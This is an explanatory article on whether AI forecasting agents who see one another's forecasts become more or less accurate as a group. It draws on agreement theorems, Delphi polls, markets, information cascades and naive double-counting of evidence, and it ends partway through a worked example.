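# Does making AI agents announce their forecasts improve or degrade collective accuracy?

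## What counts as announcing a forecast, and what is it meant to achieve?

Governments, companies and researchers have long asked several forecasters the same question and combined the answers, because the average of a group's estimates is usually closer to the truth than a typical member's. Many now do the same with AI agents, which are programs built on language models that gather evidence, reason about it and return an answer. Whoever sets up such a group must choose whether the agents work alone until the end or see one another's views along the way. Sharing views can spread a fact that only one agent found, but it can also spread one agent's mistake.

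Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, asked three copies of GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, whether Donald Trump would meet Vladimir Putin by November 30, 2025. Each copy received partly different news documents. Working alone, the agents forecast 97%, 3% and 97%, an average of 66%. The two agents at 97% had read about the presidents' August summit in Alaska and mistaken it for the meeting in question. The agent at 3% had documents that treated the summit as over, with nothing new scheduled. After reading one another's arguments, the agents forecast 7%, 4% and 8%. The meeting did not happen.

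The same system could also fail to correct a mistake. On whether Starbucks would say "Comparable Sales" during an earnings call, the agents began at 94%, 94% and 96% and ended at 94%, 94% and 93%. The company's documents use a longer phrase, "Comparable Store Sales", which did not count. All three agents had missed this difference, so none could correct the others.

### Beliefs, evidence and a benchmark

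An announcement is any interim belief that other agents can see before the group's answer is final. It can be a stated probability, a trade that moves a public price, a choice, or a comment. In the Putin case, agents saw one another's arguments and the documents behind them, but not one another's percentages. Still, an argument that the summit is already over leaves little doubt about which way its author leans. Li and colleagues withheld the percentages on purpose. They argue that a bare probability doesn't show which document is behind a disagreement, and that in practice other agents drift towards the number.

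An independent forecast is one that an agent makes before seeing any other agent's forecast. Forecasts that are independent in this sense can still have correlated errors, because copies of one model can make the same mistake without any contact.

A private signal is evidence that one agent holds and the others do not. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026), which studies agents that bet on their own answers, distinguishes two reasons why language models might disagree. Copies of one model may receive different contexts for the same question, so they differ only in what they have read. Or different models may receive only the same question, so none has a private signal and their forecasts differ because of the models themselves. Announcing a forecast can share evidence that other agents lack in the first case, but at most another interpretation of the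 same facts in the second. Real groups often mix the two, and a survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), recommends that evaluations of such groups report both how diverse the models are and how much their evidence overlaps.

The full-information forecast is the probability that a perfect reasoner would give if it had every agent's evidence. It can be far from the average of the agents' forecasts. Suppose an event starts at even odds, and each of three agents has a separate clue that is twice as likely to appear if the event is going to happen. Each agent, reasoning perfectly, forecasts 67%, so the average is also 67%. A perfect reasoner with all three clues would double the odds three times, to eight to one, and forecast 89%. If all three agents had read the same clue, the full-information forecast would be 67%. The agents give the same forecasts in both cases, so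 the group can't tell from the forecasts alone which case it is in.

Announcements are supposed to close the gap between the average forecast and the full-information forecast, a process economists call information aggregation. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, tests this with signals that together settle a yes-or-no question, so the full-information forecast is either 0 or 1 and any shortfall is easy to see. Outside the laboratory, nobody knows the full-information forecast, so researchers can only compare forecasts with what happened.

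### Who sees what, and when

Most of the research uses one of four arrangements, or a mixture of them.

| Arrangement | What an agent sees of the others | When |
|---|---|---|
| Independent ensemble | Nothing | Never |
| Iterated poll | An unattributed summary of the group's forecasts | Between rounds |
| Market | The current price, which reflects every earlier trade | Before each of its own trades |
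| Discussion | Individual members' forecasts, reasons or both | Before it revises its own forecast |

The iterated poll is the oldest of these as a formal method. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, described a series of questionnaires with controlled feedback of opinion, which they had devised at the RAND Corporation to get a reliable consensus from experts. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, listed its features as unattributed opinions, several rounds with statistical feedback, and a group answer expressed as a statistic. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) uses language models in every role. Each panelist gets a persona, and a mediator reports the summary statistics and the main arguments for higher and lower values without naming anyone.

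In Galanis's market, three agents take turns trading a security that pays 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. They trade against a market scoring rule, an automated dealer that moves the price with each order. When an agent's signal points to a lower value, it sells, the price drops, and the other two have to work out what the seller knew. Some runs also let the agents post public comments.

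*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) tests the effect of discussion on groups of three agents drawn from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5. Each agent forecasts alone, then reads all three forecasts with their reasons and updates its own. The group's answer in each round is the median. Because the same agents forecast the same question before and after the exchange, any difference between the two medians comes from the exchange or from randomness in the models' output.

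Agents in an independent ensemble also disclose their forecasts, but to an aggregator, which may be a formula, a person or another model. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), several agents research a question separately and pass their forecasts to a supervisor agent. An announcement to peers can change every other agent's forecast, but a report to an aggregator comes too late to change any of them.

Aggregators also make mistakes. AIA Forecaster reports that when a language model read all the forecasts, weighed them and wrote a final one, the result was substantially less accurate than a simple average. The system's supervisor instead finds where the forecasts disagree and searches for news that might settle the matter. A bad aggregator leaves the separate forecasts intact, so anyone can still average them. But once agents have revised their forecasts after seeing one another's views, the independent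 forecasts are gone unless somebody kept a copy.

*POIROT* (2026) isolates this difference. Its agents vote on which member of an AI team caused a failure, either alone or after reading every agent's self-assessment. Reading the self-assessments raised the share of unanimous votes in all nine pairings of model and benchmark, from a range of 0–39% to a range of 30–79%. On a benchmark built around a team of trading agents, the accuracy of the group's verdict fell by 49 percentage points, both with a DeepSeek model and with OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B.

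### Scoring a probability

Comparing probability forecasts requires a scoring rule, which turns a probability and an outcome into a number, because a forecast of 70% is neither right nor wrong when the event occurs. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe, and strictly proper if any other statement gets a worse expected score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to Brier, who in 1950 wanted a rule that forecasters could not exploit by stating probabilities they did not believe.

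Lower is better for both the Brier score and log loss. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. The same forecast scores −ln 0.7 = 0.36 if the event happens and −ln 0.3 = 1.20 if it does not.

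Forecasters get the lowest expected Brier score by stating the probability they believe. For a forecaster who believes 70%, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Stating 90% to sound decisive gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, and hedging down to 50% also gives 0.25. In general, a forecaster who believes *p* and states *x* expects a Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*x* − *p*)². Only the last term depends on the statement, and it is zero when *x* equals *p*. Expected log loss is also lowest for the honest forecast, at 0.61 for 70%, compared with 0.69 for 50% and 0.76 for 90%.

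The two rules penalize confident mistakes very differently. A 99% forecast of something that does not happen receives a penalty of 0.98 under the Brier score, which cannot exceed 1, and 4.61 under log loss, which has no upper limit. One very bad forecast can dominate an average of log losses, so Schneider and Schramm, who use log loss, repeat their analysis with Brier scores. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. A small gain from announcements under one rule therefore does not guarantee a gain under the other.

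Many studies of AI teams count only right and wrong answers. For a probability, this means checking whether the forecast fell on the correct side of 50%, which is a proper but not strictly proper score. As *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains, such a score does not distinguish between forecasts on the same side of 50%, so an agent that believes 70% can state 99% without lowering its score. If agents forecast independently, an aggregator could in principle correct for this exaggeration, but if they share their forecasts, the exaggerated number reaches every other agent first.

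Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, say that proper scoring rules encourage forecasters to be careful as well as honest. That holds when the score has consequences for the forecaster. If nobody trains or pays a language model based on its score, the rule only measures the quality of its forecasts.

### The group's error and its members' errors

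An exact identity connects the error of an average to the errors of the individual estimates behind it:

**squared error of the group average = mean squared error of the individuals − variance of their estimates**

The one-line proof splits each individual's error into the individual's difference from the group average and the average's difference from the truth, then squares the error and averages across individuals. The cross terms cancel because differences from an average sum to zero. Krogh and Vedelsby derived the result for groups of neural networks in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, and remarked that a million identical networks hold no more information than one.

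Suppose three agents estimate a quantity whose true value is 50, and their estimates are 40, 60 and 80. The average estimate is 60, so the group's squared error is 100. The individual squared errors are 100, 100 and 900, with a mean of 366.7. The variance of the estimates is 266.7, and subtracting it from 366.7 gives the group's squared error of 100.

Now the agents announce their estimates, and each moves halfway to the average, giving 50, 60 and 70. Their mean squared error falls to 166.7, less than half its earlier value. Their estimates are also much closer together, with a variance of 66.7. The average is still 60 and its squared error is still 100, so someone who receives only the average gains nothing.

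Announcements can also increase the group's error. If they instead draw the agents to 60, 64 and 68, perhaps because the agent at 80 argues well, the mean individual error falls from 366.7 to 206.7, but the group's error rises from 100 to 196.

The identity also doesn't imply that more disagreement must make a group more accurate, although *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) notes that some people have taken it as proof of this. Changing the estimates changes both the variance and the mean individual error. If the three estimates are spread out to 20, 60 and 100, the variance quadruples to 1,066.7, but the mean individual error rises by the same amount, to 1,166.7, and the group's error stays at 100.

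Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, restate the identity in terms of change, so that the change in individual error equals the change in group error plus the change in variance. They checked it against 2,236 trials from six published papers in which people made estimates, mostly after seeing or discussing one another's. The estimates moved closer together in 90% of trials. In those trials, convergence alone improved individual error relative to group error by an average of 0.64 times the initial variance, compared with 0.75 for the halfway move above. Pilgrim and Becker take this as good news, and it is for people who talk and then make their own decisions, since individuals usually improve even when the group gets worse. But a person who receives a single combined number from three AI agents depends on the accuracy of the group.

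Growing agreement among agents and better individual forecasts are therefore only weak evidence that announcements helped. A study has to score the group's answer with and without the announcements. In the Putin case, the Brier score of the average forecast improved from 0.43 to 0.004 after the exchange. In *POIROT*, the group's answer can get worse even when individual agents improve. With GPT-OSS 20B on the trading benchmark, the share of individual votes that named the right culprit rose from 31% to 35% after the agents read one another's assessments, but the accuracy of the group's verdict fell by 12.7 points.

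## Can announced beliefs pool everything a group knows?

A forecast carries information about the evidence behind it. If Alice knows that Bob reasons well, and knows what kinds of evidence he might have seen, she can guess from his 80% forecast what he saw. She can then combine that guess with her own evidence and announce a new forecast, which Bob can learn from in the same way. Several theorems describe what this exchange can achieve when everyone reasons perfectly, and they make the strongest case for letting forecasters see one another's beliefs.

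Aumann (1976) proved the oldest of these results in *Agreeing to Disagree*. Suppose two people start with the same prior, meaning the probabilities they held before seeing any evidence, and then each sees different evidence and arrives at a posterior, an updated probability. If their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, they must be equal. Common knowledge is a demanding condition because each person must know both posteriors, know that the other knows them, know that the other knows that, and so on without end.

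The proof is by contradiction. Suppose it were common knowledge that Alice's posterior for an event is 90% and Bob's is 10%. Take the smallest set of possible worlds that they commonly know contains the true one. That set divides into pieces that Alice can tell apart, and her posterior is 90% in every piece, so the event has a probability of 90% across the whole set. The set also divides into pieces that Bob can tell apart, so by the same reasoning the event has a probability of 10% across it, but it cannot have both probabilities under a single prior.

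The argument depends mostly on the shared prior, which includes both a starting probability for the event and how likely each person was to see each possible piece of evidence. Without the second part, Alice couldn't work backwards from Bob's number. Aumann also leaves other premises unstated. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) identifies four, including that the two people commonly know which prior they share and that they commonly know each of them updates by conditionalization, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. Copies of one language model with the same instructions may come closer to a shared prior than two people do, but nothing guarantees that they update by this rule, or that each copy knows the others do.

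### Talking until the numbers match

Aumann's theorem covers people whose posteriors are already common knowledge. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) shows how people can reach that point by taking turns announcing their probabilities. Alice announces hers, Bob updates on it and announces his, Alice updates on that, and so on. If each person could have seen only finitely many different things, this exchange always ends with both at the same probability. But for any number of steps, there is a case in which both people repeat the same conflicting probabilities until the last step and then agree.

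In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson (2005) imagines Alice and Bob discussing whether anyone will build useful quantum computers by 2050. Bob puts the chance at 5% and Alice at 90%. If both are perfect reasoners, Alice should expect Bob to move to 90% on average after hearing her forecast, rather than to 10% or 15%, as a polite friend might. He might end up at 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows. His new estimate will reflect everything her forecast can convey plus whatever he already knew, and her best guess at a better-informed estimate is the one she already has.

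Two people can also agree before they have finished learning from each other. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) constructs a conversation in which both sides state 25% for four announcements in a row and then jump to 75%. A smaller conversation from the same construction, rescaled here to whole numbers, has 80 equally likely worlds arranged in a grid. Alice learns only the row of the true world, and Bob learns only the column.

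| | Bob's column 1 | Bob's column 2 | Bob's column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's row 1 | 9 yes, 3 no | none | 24 no |
| Alice's row 2 | none | 3 yes | 9 no |
| Alice's row 3 | 24 no | 8 yes | none |

Suppose the true world is in the top left cell. Alice sees row 1, where 9 of the 36 worlds are a yes, and announces 25%. She would have announced 25% in the other two rows too, so Bob learns nothing. He sees column 1, where 9 of 36 worlds are a yes, and also announces 25%, so they now agree. But Bob would have announced 100% in column 2 and 0% in column 3, so Alice now knows that he is in column 1. Only the top left cell fits, and she moves to 9 in 12, or 75%. Bob notices that she would have gone to 0% in row 3, so he moves to 75% too. They would have reached the same answer by showing each other their evidence.

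A system that stops its agents as soon as their forecasts match would have stopped this pair at 25%. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also prove that almost any finite sequence of alternating probabilities, however erratic, could be the opening of a conversation between two perfect reasoners. The only exceptions are sequences in which one person announces 0% or 100% and the other doesn't agree at once. So an experimenter can rarely tell from the announcements alone whether agents are reasoning badly. The experimenter also has to know what each agent saw, which is one reason to give agents artificial signals, as Galanis does.

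### When only an average is public

Many systems, such as iterated polls, publish a summary and keep the individual forecasts private. McKelvey and Page (1990), in *Public and Private Information*, studied groups of this kind, having already extended Aumann's theorem to them. If people share a prior and the average of their posteriors is common knowledge, their individual posteriors must all be equal, even though nobody has seen anyone else's. The same holds for any public statistic that sums a strictly increasing function of each person's probability.

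Their example shows how much people can learn from one number. An event starts at even odds. If it is true, each trial of some process has a 60% chance of success, and if it is false, a 40% chance. Each success multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each failure divides them by 1.5, so only the difference between the number of successes and failures matters. Three people each watch ten separate trials.

| Evidence | Successes minus failures | Odds on the event | Probability |
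|---|---|---|---|
| First person: 4 in 10 | −2 | 0.44 to 1 | .30 |
| Second person: 8 in 10 | +6 | 11.4 to 1 | .92 |
| Third person: 5 in 10 | 0 | 1 to 1 | .50 |
| All three: 17 in 30 | +4 | 5.06 to 1 | .835 |

(The first probability is .308 to three places.) The three report .30, .92 and .50, and each sees the average, .57. An outsider who took that average as the group's forecast would be well below .835.

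The three people can do better, because each knows one of the numbers that went into the average. The third person multiplies .57 by three, subtracts .50, and finds that the other two reports add up to about 1.21. Counts of 4 and 8 would give 1.23, and counts of 5 and 6 would give 1.19. No other pair comes as close, but because of rounding the third person can't tell which of these two is right. So the group's total is either 17 successes, which would justify .835, or 16, which would justify .69. The other two people reach the same two possible totals by the same method. In the second round, each person reports a probability between .69 and .835, and the average of these reports is higher if the total is 17 than if it is 16. By the third round, each can infer that the group saw 17 successes in 30, and each reports .835.

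In this example, the group reached the full-information forecast even though nobody described any evidence or saw another person's forecast before announcing their own. But the three people had to know beforehand that everyone had watched exactly ten trials, that no two of them had watched the same trials, and that the others were doing the same arithmetic. If two of them had watched the same ten trials, the subtraction would still have produced a total, but it would have counted those trials twice.

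### Forty runs with people

McKelvey and Page then tested whether real people could do this. They ran the procedure 40 times with three subjects in each run. Subjects began with private data, then reported probabilities. After each of the first four rounds, the experimenters announced the average, and subjects could revise. In round six the experimenters revealed the pooled data to see what subjects reported when they didn't have to infer anything about other people.

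Measured against the theory's perfect reasoners, inexperienced subjects were 69% efficient and experienced subjects were 85% efficient. McKelvey and Page concluded that the model roughly predicted what people did, but that people were clearly less efficient and pooled only part of their information.

As the rounds went on, subjects put less and less weight on their own data. In theory they should, since a good public average gradually comes to reflect everybody's private data, and a subject who kept adding their own would count it twice. But this average also reflected everybody's mistakes. A subject who misread the first average made a poor second report, which passed the error to the other two through the second average. Performance fell in round five, as errors fed back into the average that everyone had come to rely on.

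The 85% figure can't be taken as typical, because the subjects faced a problem with a known structure. All the data were of one kind, and everyone could have written down in advance what the others might have seen. Forecasters estimating whether two presidents will meet by November lack these advantages. Still, the gap between 69% and 85% suggests that people get better with practice at working backwards from a public number.

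### Perfect reasoners who learn nothing

Announced beliefs can fail to pool what a group knows even when nobody makes a mistake. In one example, Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin in private and forecast whether the two coins match. However their own coin landed, the other coin has a 50% chance of matching it, so both announce 50%. Neither learns anything from the other's announcement, and repeating the announcements doesn't help. All the conditions of Aumann's theorem hold, including common knowledge of the posteriors, and the posteriors are equal, as the theorem predicts. Yet if Alice and Bob told each other how their coins landed, they would know for certain whether the coins match. Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, call this a false consensus.

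Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis recognized in 1982 that agreement could fall short of the pooled answer, but they argued that such cases are rare. If one picks the prior probabilities at random, then with probability 1 a single step of their process reaches the answer that direct sharing would give. For example, suppose Alice and Bob each see one of two coins that land heads 51% of the time, and they forecast whether the coins match. Alice announces 51% if she sees heads and 49% if she sees tails. Bob can infer from her announcement what she saw, so his next forecast is 0% or 100%.

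The argument works only if announcements are exact and the listener can interpret a difference of two percentage points. If the coins land heads 50.1% of the time and Alice and Bob round to whole percentages, they stay at 50% forever. The forecasts in Li and colleagues' Putin case were also whole percentages, and a language model's forecast can easily change by a few points from one run to the next. Nobody could use such forecasts to detect a signal as faint as the one in the coin example.

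Cases like the two coins also arise outside puzzles. Li and colleagues' Starbucks question depended on two facts, the company's usual wording and the rule that this wording did not count. If one agent had known only the first fact and another only the second, both could have stayed near 94%, because neither fact alone is a reason to change the forecast. Seeing each other's 94% would have reassured them. If either agent had shared the fact it knew, that would have settled the question.

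### Substitutes and complements

Two pieces of evidence are substitutes if each is less useful to someone who already has the other, and complements if each is more useful. The coins are an extreme case of complements. Someone who knows neither coin forecasts 50%, with an expected squared error of 0.25. Learning only Alice's coin leaves that error unchanged, but learning it when you already know Bob's cuts the error to zero.

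Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, call an information structure "rectangle substitutes" if the value of extra evidence diminishes in the sense above, and still does after any partial disclosure of what Alice and Bob saw. They proved that under this condition, two perfect reasoners who nearly agree are also nearly accurate, meaning close to the full-information forecast, no matter how they came to agree or how little they said. The two also stay close to agreement afterwards, so the sudden jump from 25% to 75% can't happen. Economists who study markets have a related condition, separability, which concerns the security that people trade.

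The theorem's numerical guarantee is weak. If a quarter of the expected squared gap between the two forecasts is at most ε, the expected squared distance of either forecast from the full-information forecast is at most 10 times the cube root of ε. Guaranteeing a typical error of at most ten percentage points means keeping that squared distance to at most 0.01, which requires ε to be at most one in a billion. Alice and Bob would have to agree to within less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Worst-case bounds are often far too pessimistic for ordinary cases, so the theorem is better evidence about which kinds of evidence are safe than about how closely two forecasts need to match. If a situation violates the theorem's condition by a small amount δ, the bound increases by only δ.

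Kong and Schoenebeck reach a similar conclusion for any number of people, using a simpler kind of substitutes, signals that are independent of one another once the outcome is fixed. They show that a group with such signals can't get stuck in a false consensus. If no member's private signal would add more than ε units of information to what is already public, then all the private signals together can add at most ε times the number of members. The proof relies on subadditivity, which means that the signals together add no more information than the sum of what each would add alone, and this doesn't hold for the two coins.

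They also show that one round is enough if every member announces an exact probability and the others can see who announced what. The trials in McKelvey and Page's example are signals of this type. Had the three people seen one another's first reports, each could have multiplied the odds, 0.44 × 11.4 × 1, and reached 5.06 to 1 immediately. Because they saw only the average, they needed another round. An unattributed summary protects people from deferring to a prominent colleague, but it leaves out information that perfect reasoners could use.

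Both results still assume that people know how their evidence is related. Agents with separate clues can announce the same 67% as agents who have all read one clue. Identical evidence is the most extreme kind of substitute, so perfect reasoners reach the forecast their combined evidence supports in either case. Real agents who can't tell the two cases apart have no rule that works for both.

### How much talking it takes

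Aaronson proved that two people with a common prior can reach approximate agreement without exchanging everything they know. If they take turns stating their expectations, they will agree to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most 1/(δε²) messages. They need at most 64 messages to agree within 25 points with 75% probability, and at most 1,000 to agree within ten points with 90% probability. Aaronson had initially conjectured that such conversations would take too long to be practical, and that this explained why honest, intelligent people go on disagreeing.

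The bound is the same whether Alice and Bob each have a lifetime of reading or a page of notes. The proof tracks the average squared value of the forecasts, taken over everything that might have happened. Forecasts become more extreme on average as people learn, so this quantity can only grow. As long as Alice and Bob still disagree by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message raises it by more than δε². Since forecasts lie between 0 and 1, it can never exceed 1, so the probability of such a disagreement must eventually fall below δ.

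The messages also do not need to be precise. Aaronson imagines a listener, Charlie, who shares the prior and hears the whole conversation but has no evidence of his own. Alice can use a two-bit message to announce only whether her forecast is well above Charlie's, well below it or about the same, and the number of messages stays of the same order. For larger groups, the bound on the number of messages grows with the number of people and with the square of the number of steps it takes a message to cross the network.

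Some of the 1,000 messages may be necessary. Aaronson gives a case in which stating and restating exact forecasts takes almost 1/ε² messages, because every announcement resolves one disagreement and creates another. A different procedure needs only two messages, one from Alice and one from Bob, each with noise deliberately added to part of it. These results concern only agreement, and the two people with coins satisfy the bound without sending any messages. Aaronson adds that it's hard to prove anything if a group's shared prior is wrong about the world, a warning that applies especially to copies of a single model.

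His theorem also requires reasoning that no real agent can carry out. His procedure for imitating perfect reasoners with limited computing power takes time exponential in 1/ε⁶, and he says it isn't practical. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces perfect reasoning with a condition that ordinary software can meet. In its example, a model and a doctor discuss a new patient each day and later learn the outcome. The model is "conversation calibrated" if its forecasts are right on average given what the doctor has just said. For instance, on the days when the doctor said 40% and the model replied 70%, the event should have happened 70% of the time. The doctor has to meet the same condition.

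If both parties meet this condition, Collina and colleagues recover Aaronson's bound. Given enough days, the two agree within ε after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of them. On those days, their final forecasts have a lower squared error than either had at the start, and longer conversations bring larger gains. If the doctor names a treatment each time rather than a probability, the limit falls to 1/(εδ) rounds, or 100 for the ten-point case above. Collina and colleagues also give an efficient way to make any forecasting model meet the condition. For AI agents, this condition is far more plausible than a common prior, because a developer can check it against a record of past forecasts. However, it takes many resolved questions, and it only ensures improvement on each party's starting forecast, which may still leave both far from the full-information forecast.

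The most recent work is the least encouraging about communicating through forecasts. In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026) study how two agents with different observations should communicate so that somebody can take a good action. They describe problems that a short, well-designed exchange would solve, but in which the agents immediately agree on the best action and get almost none of the available benefit. Continuing to talk until the agreement can no longer change, which they call lasting agreement, guarantees some benefit, but in some problems the number of rounds this takes grows in proportion to the number of things each agent might have observed. An agent that could have seen any of 1,000 things can report which one it saw in ten bits, while an exchange of best guesses could need on the order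 of 1,000 rounds.

Bedaywi and colleagues design an alternative in which each agent sorts its possible observations into a few groups, chosen for their bearing on the decision, and reports only which group its observation falls in. If a short, useful exchange exists, a computer can find a reasonably short one in a practical amount of time, and its length doesn't depend on how many observations are possible. The method needs a full description of the problem, including the probability of every pair of observations, which nobody has for a question about next month's news. Agents working on such a question can still easily send one another the documents they found, and that works for complements as well as substitutes.

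## How can announcements make a group less accurate?

Announcements can make even a group of perfect reasoners less accurate than if its members had voted without announcing their forecasts, and real reasoners can go wrong in more ways. On average, hearing an announcement never makes a perfect reasoner's own forecast worse, because it can disregard an uninformative one. But an agent may sensibly ignore its own evidence because of what others chose, count one early signal many times, stay too close to a number it was shown, or look for less evidence because a forecast already exists.

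### Choices that hide the evidence

Banerjee (1992) and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) explained how sensible people can ignore what they know. Suppose agents take turns choosing between A and B, one of which is right, with even odds at the start. Each agent has a private signal that is right 70% of the time, and sees the earlier choices but not the signals behind them. An agent whose evidence is evenly balanced follows its own signal.

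The first agent follows its signal. The second agent's choice also reveals its signal, because if the two signals conflict, the evidence is balanced and it follows its own. If both choose A, the third agent also chooses A, even if its own signal points to B, because the evidence still favors A by two signals to one. Its choice therefore reveals nothing about its signal, so the fourth agent and every later agent are in the same position, which is called an information cascade. If the first two choices differ, they cancel out, and the third agent is in the same position as the first.

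If each agent alone is right with probability 0.7, both agents in a new pair are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, both are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and they split with probability 0.42. Only a matching pair starts a cascade, so the chance that the cascade is wrong is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49), or 15.5%. Adding agents doesn't lower that chance. A majority vote among agents who couldn't see one another's choices would be wrong 12.6% of the time with seven agents and less than 2% of the time with 25.

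Each agent in the cascade is right to follow the others, because doing so roughly halves the 30% error rate it would have alone. Eyster and Rabin (2010) stress that herding among perfect reasoners falls short only of what the group could have achieved by pooling its evidence. Herding doesn't make these agents overconfident either. The third agent knows that the cascade rests on two signals, so it is 84.5% sure that the cascade is correct, and the hundredth agent is no surer. An agent with an unusually strong contrary signal, say one that is right 90% of the time, would go against the crowd, and everyone after it would understand why.

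If the agents announce probabilities instead of choices, the problem disappears. The first agent announces 70% or 30%, depending on its signal. If it announces 70%, the second announces 84.5% if its signal agrees and 50% if it doesn't. After an announcement of 84.5%, a third agent with a contrary signal announces 70%, whereas it would have repeated "A" if agents announced only choices. Each signal multiplies or divides the odds by 7/3, so anyone can infer an agent's signal from how its forecast differs from the previous one. The last forecast is therefore the same as one made with all the signals.

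Rounding brings back a little of the problem. Suppose agents round to the nearest ten percentage points, and five more signals have favoured A than B. An agent whose own signal points to B would still be 96.7% sure of A, so it would announce 100%, as would an agent whose signal points to A. Learning stops there. The chance that the wrong answer reaches a lead of *k* signals first is 1 in 1 + (7/3)^*k*, which gives these figures:

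| What the agents announce | Lead at which learning stops | Chance of stopping on the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| A choice | 2 signals | 15.5% |
| A probability, to the nearest ten points | 5 signals | 1.4% |
| A probability, to the nearest point | 8 signals | 0.1% |
| An exact probability | Never | None |

Eyster and Rabin prove a general version of this. The maximum chance of a mistaken herd falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of possible announcements.

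In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997), subjects each saw a private draw from one of two urns, then took turns publicly predicting which urn it came from. They were paid for correct predictions. Cascades formed in most of the periods in which the early predictions leaned clearly one way. *Information Cascades* (Hung and Plott, 2001) replicated the experiment and also found substantial cascades in a version that rewarded people for matching one another's reports, as some committees do.

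However, *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010), which combined 13 cascade experiments, found that most people stuck with their own signal even when following others was the better choice. The average player followed others only when the odds against their own signal exceeded 2 to 1, although any odds above even would have justified it.

In *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, a comment on Weizsäcker's paper of the same title, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) found that he had overstated this. He had worked out which choices would have paid from how often each signal turned out to be right in the data, but the subjects knew the true rates and had to go by those. By his measure, even simulated players who responded strongly to incentives looked stubborn. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues used the true rates on nearly the same data, about 30,000 decisions. When subjects should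 have followed others, they did so 60% of the time rather than 44%, and they earned 87% of what they could have. In a later experiment with almost 20,000 decisions, the same researchers found hardly any bias towards one's own signal. So the stubbornness probably exists, but it is much weaker than Weizsäcker's figure suggests.

This kind of stubbornness can help a group. A third agent who follows a signal for B after two choices of A will be wrong 70% of the time, but every later agent learns which signal it saw. The experiments measured only the loss to the person choosing.

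How much people follow also depends on the form of the announcement. *An Experimental Test of Advice and Social Learning* (Çelen, Kariv and Schotter, 2010) reports an experiment in which eight people in turn received private numbers between −10 and 10 and predicted whether the sum of all eight was positive. Some saw the previous person's choice, and others saw only that person's advice. The adviser earned a dollar if the next person got it right, so the best advice was to repeat one's own choice, and the two kinds of announcement should have been equally informative. Yet subjects leaned towards the previous person's advice 74.1% of the time and towards their choice only 44.2% of the time. Those who followed did so just as strongly in both cases. In this task advice raised people's earnings, because those who saw only choices had followed too little.

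### Counting the same evidence again

Listeners can infer a forecaster's new information from an exact probability only if they know what earlier information it already reflects. Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018), in *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, give the example of financial analysts who read one another's reports before writing their own. If yesterday's reports were all great and today's is merely good, today's analyst must have found bad news. A reader who takes every report at face value would mistake today's for more good news.

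Eyster and Rabin (2010) worked out what happens when everyone makes this mistake. The arithmetic is easiest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). A probability of 50% has log-odds of zero, and independent pieces of evidence combine by adding their log-odds. Let *s*₁ be the log-odds that the first agent's signal justifies on its own, *s*₂ the second agent's, and so on. An agent who reasons correctly adds its own signal to the latest announcement, which already contains every earlier signal. A naive agent adds up all the earlier announcements as if each were new evidence.

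| Agent | Correct announcement | Naive announcement |
|---|---|---|
| First | *s*₁ | *s*₁ |
| Second | *s*₁ + *s*₂ | *s*₁ + *s*₂ |
| Third | *s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃ | 2*s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃ |
| Fourth | *s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃ + *s*₄ | 4*s*₁ + 2*s*₂ + *s*₃ + *s*₄ |

The doubling continues with each agent. If *T* is the sum of the announcements a naive agent sees, it announces *T* plus its own signal. The next agent sees *T* and that announcement, which add up to 2*T* plus the one new signal. In the tenth agent's announcement, the weights on the ten signals are 256, 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1, which add up to 512. The first signal should have a tenth of the total weight but has half, as it does in every announcement from the second onwards.

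Suppose ten agents announce forecasts in turn, each with a signal that could be of any strength but here justifies 70% confidence on its own. The first signal points to the wrong answer and the other nine point to the right one. A perfect reasoner with all ten signals would be 99.9% sure of the right answer. But the first agent gives the right answer only a 30% chance, and the second, a naive agent, cancels that forecast with its own signal and announces 50%. The third sees forecasts of 30% and 50%, cancels the first with its own signal, and also announces 50%, as does every agent after it.

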